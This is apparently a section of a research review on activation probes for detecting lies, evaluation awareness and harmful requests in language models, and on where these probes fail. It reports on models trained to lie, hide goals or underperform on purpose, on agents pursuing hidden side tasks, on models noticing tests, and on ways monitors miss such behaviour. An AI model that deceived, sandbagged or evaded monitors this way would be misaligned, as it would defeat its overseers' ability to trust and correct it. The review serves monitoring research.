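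Some comparisons between probes don't hold across models. The PCA probe and the logistic probe learn from nearly identical instruction pairs, but with the same persona prompt, the PCA probe scored far higher on Llama (0.824 against 0.438) and far lower on Gemma 3 (0.201 against 0.613). The two probes differ in fitting method, layer and one word of the instruction, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests with conflicting properties but only 0.171 with the persona prompt, so other misleading cues must still affect it.

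The AUROC of a simple truth probe on the original prompts also rose from 0.628 to 0.900 when the probe used the marker that ends the assistant's turn instead of the last token of the statement. In the experiment by Natarajan and colleagues, however, the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance. That share depends on which options the experiment included, so it doesn't show that the choice is unimportant in general.

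### More rows or more families

Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed coverage on a much larger scale, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, each with its own topic or type of interaction. Nineteen families, with 76% of the transcripts, add a follow-up question to existing datasets, such as "Did you answer accurately?", answered honestly or dishonestly. The other nine include deception games, pressure to lie and false reports about the results of software tools.

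The full training set has 152,980 rows. The largest Qwen model tested has 4,096 dimensions per layer, so each layer's linear probe had about 37 training examples per dimension. At that ratio, a linear probe could not perfectly separate randomly labelled examples, although it could have in the earlier truth and deception studies. The hyperparameter search selected zero weight decay for all four probe types, but training still ended once validation loss stopped improving.

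When probes were trained on more rows from the same 28 families, their AUROC on agents with hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena kept rising up to the full set. The gains from 39,000 to 152,980 rows were mostly small, between 0.003 and 0.007 for linear probes and between 0.004 and 0.026 for the small transformer. The 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in nine of 12 combinations of model and probe. One neural-network probe gained 0.175 on Kimi K3, but its smaller training set was a single random draw, and its optimiser settings came from another model and suited this one poorly.

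To separate the effect of rows from that of families, they fixed the number of rows and varied the number of families, training 640 probes on the largest Qwen model. They repeated each setting with ten random orders of the families. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a reliable gain from more families, where about three would be expected by chance, and one showed a reliable loss. Fifteen of the 16 gains occurred at 6,000 rows, and nine of those were gains over a single family, ranging from 0.016 to 0.049 AUROC. The number of families changed mean AUROC by at most 0.015 at 15,000 rows and at most 0.005 at 39,000.

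On this test, the gains came mainly from more rows. Adding families helped a little compared with training on just one. But a single family has at most about 7,500 usable rows, so the experimenters could compare only 14 and 28 families at 39,000 rows, and couldn't test whether that many rows from one family would do as well.

This result is compatible with the other two studies, where instructions were important. The standard instruction probe learns from a single contrast, whereas one family here can include thousands of different conversations and many follow-up questions. Most families are also built in the same way, and the experimenters tested the probes with a similar follow-up question after each of the agent's actions. Another family of the same kind adds less than the forced wrong answers of von Klinski and colleagues, which changed how the label related to other cues. The number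 of families is therefore an imperfect measure of coverage.

The type of probe mattered more on familiar data than on new data. On held-out rows from the training families, mean AUROC was 0.925 for the linear probes and 0.998 for the transformer probe. On SHADE-Arena, the AUROCs of the four probe types were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. Kimi K3 was an exception, with 0.89 for the linear probes and 0.98 for the transformer probe.

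### A deception signal or something that accompanies it

Researchers who see a general signal can point to transfer, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple statements and used them to detect concealed insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues argue that such probes detect an intention to deceive, because the training input ends before the statement becomes true or false and changing the facts hardly affects the results. Their probes for 16 kinds of deceptive instruction also fell into four groups with similar scores, which suggests a few shared directions rather than one for each kind of lie.

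The best evidence against a purely textual explanation comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny this when asked. The model behaved normally for free-tier customers, so changing one line of the prompt changes whether the same denial is a lie. For business customers, the probe separated the model's lies from its honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. For free-tier customers, it flagged only 2% of the denials about the cloud provider as lies.

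Probe AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models with hidden goals. The lowest, 0.63, was for a model whose goal was to underperform at mathematics, and it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The model may not have represented the goal as its own without the example. These results are less general because all eight models derive from one base model. The experimenters also kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's written reasoning, which probably removed ambiguous cases.

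Sceptics can explain much of the older evidence without assuming a deception signal. In every pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the label also identifies which instruction the model received. In a 2024 study cited by Natarajan and colleagues, Levy concluded that a probe of this kind mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Natarajan and colleagues also saw the default probe flag harmless fiction. The probe also flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the prompt included an instruction to protect Boeing's reputation.

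Pooled scores can hide this kind of specialisation. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for DolusChat-trained lie detectors on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, respectively. At the thresholds used in practice, the detectors caught only 9% and 2% of the models' spontaneous lies. The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the missed lies were subtle. The high AUROCs would still mislead a user who wants to catch spontaneous lies.

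Part of the disagreement is about what a probe should detect. An actor playing a medieval physician says false things without deceiving anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's false answers in such a role as lies because they contradict what the assistant would normally say and may still harm a user. A probe for deceptive intent could reasonably not flag them. Failures on the compliance test are harder to excuse this way, because ranking a correct answer in the wrong brackets as less truthful than an incorrect one is a mistake under either definition.

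Hollinsworth and colleagues define their target as a statement that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. Their results suggest that probes can detect such statements in many settings, but don't show that the same probes would detect a misleading answer in which every sentence is true.

When Cooney and colleagues moved from prompted lies to models trained to conceal something, the instruction probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, while its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked examples fairly well, but its threshold no longer separated the classes. It also did badly on models that were only prompted to conceal the user's gender, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause of its failure.

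### How well the main claims hold up

The evidence for truth probes is strongest on simple factual statements. Linear probes distinguish true statements from false ones on topics absent from their training data, in several model families and with several fitting methods. Wu and Wei's scaling experiments support this with a large test set. It remains unclear whether the result extends beyond short statements of well-known facts.

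There is also good evidence that probes trained on broad data can help monitor agents. The result holds for four probe types, on large models from three families, in two environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. BashArena has 628 tasks and about 3,100 episodes per agent, but only four kinds of side task. SHADE-Arena contributed 14 scenarios, chosen partly because their steps were easy to label. The published intervals come from resampling episodes, so they understate the uncertainty about new scenarios. Performance can also depend on the probe type. On BashArena with Kimi K3, the two probes that read many tokens scored between 0.97 and 0.99, and the two single-token probes scored between 0.73 and 0.85.

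The evidence that probes can expose a model's hidden goals comes from experiments with strong controls but few independent cases. Eight models built on one base are enough to show that detection is possible, but not to estimate how often it would succeed on a new model. The model's tendency to admit the lie, measured from its output probabilities, was about as informative as the transformer probe (median AUROC 0.913 and 0.908 respectively), which weakens the case for needing a probe here.

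It is well established that many lie detectors respond to cues other than truth, because this happened with detectors built from logistic regression, PCA and differences from a single pair. Which detector fails on which cue is much less certain. For example, DolusChat scored 0.032 on the compliance test with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4.

The weakest claim is that one pair of instructions yields a universal deception detector. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets. The evidence that matching instructions to datasets helps comes from one layer of one model, and the best instructions were chosen after the results were known. Using the probe's coefficients to locate where a model represents deception would also depend on a single penalty. In the penalty sweep described earlier, a truth probe's leading features changed almost completely while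 its training accuracy barely moved.

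## Probes whose labels coincide with the source of the text

The deception probes in the previous section could detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie. Probes for evaluation awareness and harmful requests often have a similar but larger problem, because all the positive texts come from one dataset and all the negative texts from another. The label then coincides with every other difference between the datasets, such as topic, length, layout and author. Adding rows from the same datasets makes the estimate of the difference between them more precise, but that may not be the difference the analyst wants to detect.

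A mean-difference probe shows how this happens. Suppose that harmfulness shifts activations by 1 unit either way along one direction, and that the two datasets' writing styles shift them by 2 units either way along a perpendicular direction. The noise has unit variance in each of 5,120 dimensions. In the training data the two shifts always occur together, so the probe's direction ends up with twice as much style as harmfulness. The earlier approximation for mean-difference probes gives these accuracies:

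| Training examples | Same two datasets | New texts in a neutral style | New texts with the styles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 84% | 58% | 28% |
| 2,400 | 97% | 65% | 13% |
| 24,000 | 99% | 67% | 9% |
| Unlimited | 99% | 67% | 9% |

A probe that used only the harmfulness direction would be 84% accurate on all three kinds of test. With more data, the actual probe becomes more accurate on familiar datasets but less accurate on harmful requests written in the harmless style. Tuning λ on held-out texts from the same two datasets doesn't help, because style also predicts the label in those texts.

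### Evaluation awareness and model size

The main probe in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* comes from 203 prompts, such as a question about whether the model knows it is being evaluated. Each prompt has two possible answers, and the probe's direction is the average difference between the activations at the two answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as a test or as ordinary use. The experimenters chose the layer using the same 400 prompts, so this figure slightly overstates the probe's performance.

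The experimenters applied the probe to four sets of prompts designed to test for deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-play prompts and 37% of the last set. They concluded that such evaluations may already look artificial to models. But the probe also tended to misclassify real users' mathematics questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems, so it may have been detecting resemblance to benchmarks.

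*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* used the same 203 training prompts and the same 400 test prompts. It reports that awareness follows a power law over 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Two decisions weaken this claim:

- The measure of awareness is the distance between the best layer's AUROC and 0.5. An AUROC of 0.2 therefore counts as much as one of 0.8, although the probe has ranked the prompts the wrong way round.
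- The main analysis excludes the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. The paper suggests that these models had seen benchmark data in training, but it did not test this on the 400 prompts. It names only ten models in the four remaining families.

A closer look within families found no such law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied the same training and test prompts to 11 models:

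| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | AUROC at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

With 200 prompts in each class, an AUROC near 0.75 has a 95% margin of about ±0.05. The two largest Qwen models are therefore indistinguishable, but sampling error in the test set probably doesn't explain Gemma's decline. Two tests for memorised benchmark text found no sign that Qwen had seen these prompts. Manek took the highest AUROC instead of the greatest distance from 0.5 and used different models, so either difference could explain some of the disagreement with the earlier paper. Even so, the results rule out a law that holds in every model family. The earlier learning curves are another reason for caution, because probes on larger models can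 learn faster from the same 203 prompts.

The layers at which the probes worked best also suggest that they relied on surface features. Manek recorded the activations entering each layer, and the probe on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did best at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first of 48 layers. If the numbering is as the paper describes, the probe was reading token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the model processes any context. Averaging a probe's score over token embeddings amounts to a weighted word count. A difference in vocabulary between the two kinds of prompt is therefore a simpler explanation for this model's result than Manek's suggestion that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier.

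### Crossing context with format

The experiment on benchmark formats in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, introduced earlier, varied both whether a prompt came from a test and whether it looked like one. It used four sets of prompts:

- Test prompts in benchmark format come from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three collections of exam-style questions.
- Test prompts in casual format are the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.
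- Ordinary prompts in casual format are the first messages of users in ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.
- Ordinary prompts in benchmark format are ShareGPT messages that another language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the ShareGPT messages. The experimenter therefore sampled ShareGPT messages to match the benchmark questions' lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two sets. The standard probe was a logistic regression trained on only these two sets, using standardised activations from Llama 3.1 8B and scikit-learn's default penalty (C = 1). With 2,152 examples and 4,096 dimensions, n/d is 0.53, too low for training accuracy to be informative.

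A second probe trained on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test, using activations from layer 24:

| Prompts | Standard training | Training on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The result for the standard probe is convincing. Changing the format of ordinary prompts made the probe misclassify between 94% and 95% of them at every layer reported. Rewrites in an academic tone came from the same rewriting model but had almost no effect, so the probe was not just detecting machine-written text. Some rewritten prompts at first included an answer, but removing the answers raised the error rate from between 55% and 70% to about 94%.

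The standard probe depends on the format of the text, so it can't show whether a model has recognised a test in any other way. This makes it unsuitable as a measure of awareness, even if a model could reasonably take a user's question rewritten with four answer options for a test.

### What the repaired probe may have learned

The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% is weaker evidence that the second probe found an abstract concept of evaluation. The reasons below are inferred from the earlier cluster argument and are not findings of the paper.

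The prompts come from only four sets, so if each set forms a tight cluster, a probe may be able to fit any labelling of the sets. The test prompts were a random 20% from the same sets, so a probe that recognised the sets would also do well on the test. Each rewritten prompt has the same label as the ShareGPT message it came from. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, memorised content can raise the score further.

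The perfect score on casual test prompts is also suspicious because these prompts, which are single opening lines from MuTual dialogues, contain little to show that someone is testing the model. The experimenter describes them as an approximation, and they are shorter than the other prompts. The probe may simply have learned to recognise text from MuTual.

In the paper's one check on unfamiliar sources, both probes classified 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used in safety evaluations, and neither labelled any of them as a test. The experimenter takes this as a reason not to use such probes as general safety monitors. It also counts against the idea that the second probe detects evaluation as such. That probe classified every opening line from MuTual correctly, even though those lines, like harmful requests, look the same whether a tester or a user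 sends them, so this similarity alone would not explain why it missed the harmful requests.

The four sets can be divided into two equal classes in three ways: by context, by format, or diagonally, with benchmark questions and ordinary chat in one class and the other two sets in the other. The diagonal division matches no obvious concept, so training a probe on it would be a simple control and help settle the question. If this probe also scored about 98%, the success on context would be no evidence of a concept of evaluation. A low score would show that the probe can't learn every division of the sets, but it wouldn't prove that the model has the concept. A stronger test would use several benchmarks and several chat collections for each combination of context and format, and hold out whole collections for testing.

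### Why random directions are a weak baseline

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses 16 pairs of training prompts that describe the same task and differ only in whether the model is talking to a user or an evaluator, so the training labels don't coincide with a dataset. The test labels do, because the experimenters tested the direction on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They repeated the test with ten random samples. On each of six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer.

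As a control, they replaced the probe with random directions, which scored about 0.5 at every layer. They took this to confirm that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness. However, the average AUROC of random directions is 0.5 on any data, because if a direction has an AUROC of 0.8, the opposite direction has one of 0.2, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either. The average would be 0.5 even if the two sets of prompts were in different languages.

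The spread of the random scores is more informative, since it shows whether an arbitrary direction can separate the classes, as the best ones did for the sleeper agent. But even a narrow spread doesn't rule out that the probe's score comes from a difference between the sources. If MASK and WildChat prompts differed only in length, and this moved their average activations 2 units apart along one of 4,096 dimensions, with unit noise in each, a typical random direction would score within about 0.01 of 0.5. A probe direction 66 degrees away from the length direction would score 0.71, even though it had nothing to do with evaluation. Beating random directions therefore shows only that the probe's direction is related to some difference between the two datasets.

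The experimenters acknowledge that their test sets differ in topic, style and length. They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe because the training pairs hold them fixed. This is a reasonable defence of how they built the direction, but we can't tell from it which difference between MASK and WildChat produced the test score.

One of their results suggests that the sign of the separation depends on the benchmark. They set the probe's threshold using mathematics problems and factual questions as the evaluation examples. When they averaged scores over all tokens in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the resulting decision rule was reversed on MASK, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A direction that represents evaluation in general should place all three benchmarks on the same side of ordinary conversation.

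Baselines that use specific surface features are harder to beat than random directions. On the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.584 and the number of special characters had 0.598, compared with 0.517 for random directions. The probe scored 0.816, clearly higher than all three. However, neither prompt length nor the number of special characters captures vocabulary or layout, so a classifier trained on words and formatting would be a better comparison.

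The steering results in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* avoid the source problem, because they compare a model's answers to the same prompts with and without the intervention. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side made three models talk more about being tested, raising their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3 by up to about 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points. The direction is therefore related to tests, at least in these models. But it provides little information about individual prompts. In four of the six models, the probe's score correlated less with what the model said about being tested than the best of ten random directions did. Over 93% of the answers had a rating of zero, which would make a real correlation hard to detect.

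### Harmful requests and unfamiliar datasets

Many probes for harmful requests have the same design. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on one harmless dataset and one harmful dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. As earlier sections described, the probes' accuracy fell sharply on new data. To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious.

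When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on how instructions are phrased. They also found that the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

Another possible explanation for the paraphrasing result is that the probe labels most unfamiliar text as harmless, which would make any paraphrase of a harmless request look like a success. On new datasets, the same kind of probe correctly classified 79% to 95% of harmless requests but also labelled most harmful ones as harmless. Testing the probe on harmful requests paraphrased in the same way would distinguish between the two explanations.

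A lack of knowledge in the models can't explain the probes' failures. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was safe, the models answered with at least 96.5% accuracy on each of the four datasets tested, including HarmBench. Probing larger models didn't help. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes detected at most 13% of the requests in HarmBench.

More datasets improve matters but don't remove the problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. After merging two similar ones, six were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless and six were mixed. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation with a test that holds out one whole dataset at a time:

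| Model | Cross-validated AUROC | AUROC on held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the probe had more than 20 training examples per dimension, so a shortage of training data can't account for the drop. Part of the drop may come from pooling results across datasets, since a different probe scores each held-out dataset and the best thresholds vary widely between them. But performance on individual datasets was also erratic. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset targeting AI agents that use tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of them.

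A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the raw Llama activations and 96.6% from sparse-autoencoder features. The probe could therefore use the source as a shortcut, but these results don't establish that it does. Fomin tried to remove the shortcut by projecting out the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions barely changed it. Detection rose by 21 points on one collection of email attacks and fell by 34 points on the attacks against tool-using agents. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, so it is hard to remove one set without damaging the other.

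Accuracy also drops on mixed datasets. After leaving out one that was 95% malicious, Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points between the two kinds of test on the other five. The coincidence of label and source therefore can't be the whole explanation, and new kinds of attack may also be harder to recognise. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried, including reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, closed the gap. Fomin used scikit-learn's default penalty throughout, so a natural next step would be to try a stronger one chosen on held-out datasets.

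In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later improved the probes without adding training data. They appended a short instruction to each prompt, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input. They recorded the activation at the end of the instruction and then discarded the instruction, so the answer the user received did not change. On nine held-out datasets, the instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where the probe was already near its maximum.

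The names of the classes hardly mattered. Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation, raised the AUROC by 3.6 points on Llama, about as much as naming the classes "malicious" and "benign". Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean had no effect on Llama. On Gemma, the instruction to classify improved a probe trained on some sources of attacks and tested on another from 0.74 to 0.93, because it made the attack directions of different sources more similar. David and Fomin acknowledge that this better transfer doesn't show that the probe's direction represents harmfulness.

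Their scores also suggest that some earlier failures were partly due to the threshold. Even without the added instruction, the Llama probe ranked HarmBench requests above harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.81. Fomin's similar probe on the same model, trained on a somewhat different collection, had detected only 42.8% of HarmBench requests at a threshold of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.81 is still far below the 0.99 from ordinary cross-validation, and even 0.81 may be too high because the harmful and harmless prompts in this comparison come from different datasets.

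### Tests in which the source gives nothing away

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) separates label from source most cleanly. Its probes detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote both classes of training example, in varied tones, lengths and languages. The first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the researchers changed the procedure and removed examples that a simple word-count classifier could classify too easily.

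The six outside datasets used to test the probes included medical records, mental health conversations and dialogues with AI agents that use tools. Each dataset had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples, so knowing the source gave no information about the label. The mean AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.916. This is much stronger evidence of generalisation than a higher score on two datasets with opposite labels, because a probe that recognised only the source would have scored 0.5 here.

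GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the probes may have learned some of its labelling biases, although its labels mostly matched manual checks on samples. The experimenters removed ambiguous cases, which a deployed monitor would have to classify. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. A conversation can be high-stakes without being malicious, so success at detecting high-stakes conversations doesn't show that probes for harmful requests would generalise equally well.

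Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probes significantly. Synthetic data remained useful even with 256 such examples. Kramár and colleagues similarly found with Gemini that better probe designs handled long inputs, but broad generalisation also required training on diverse data.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained their probes on synthetic data, as in the high-stakes experiment, but tested them on real traffic. The final system flagged 0.05% of this traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Nearly all real traffic is presumably harmless, so this is good evidence that the system rarely raises false alarms in use. It isn't evidence that the system detects harmful texts, since a system that flagged nothing would have an even lower rate.

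The evidence of detection comes from people who spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system. None found an attack that produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an undefended model. Attackers write new texts specifically to avoid detection, so a probe that recognised only the style of its training data should have been easy to evade. But the linear probe is only the first stage, and it passes suspicious conversations to a second stage that combines a probe with a separately trained language-model classifier. Only the second stage can block an answer. The results therefore support the system as a whole but don't show how well the linear probe would withstand the same attacks by itself.
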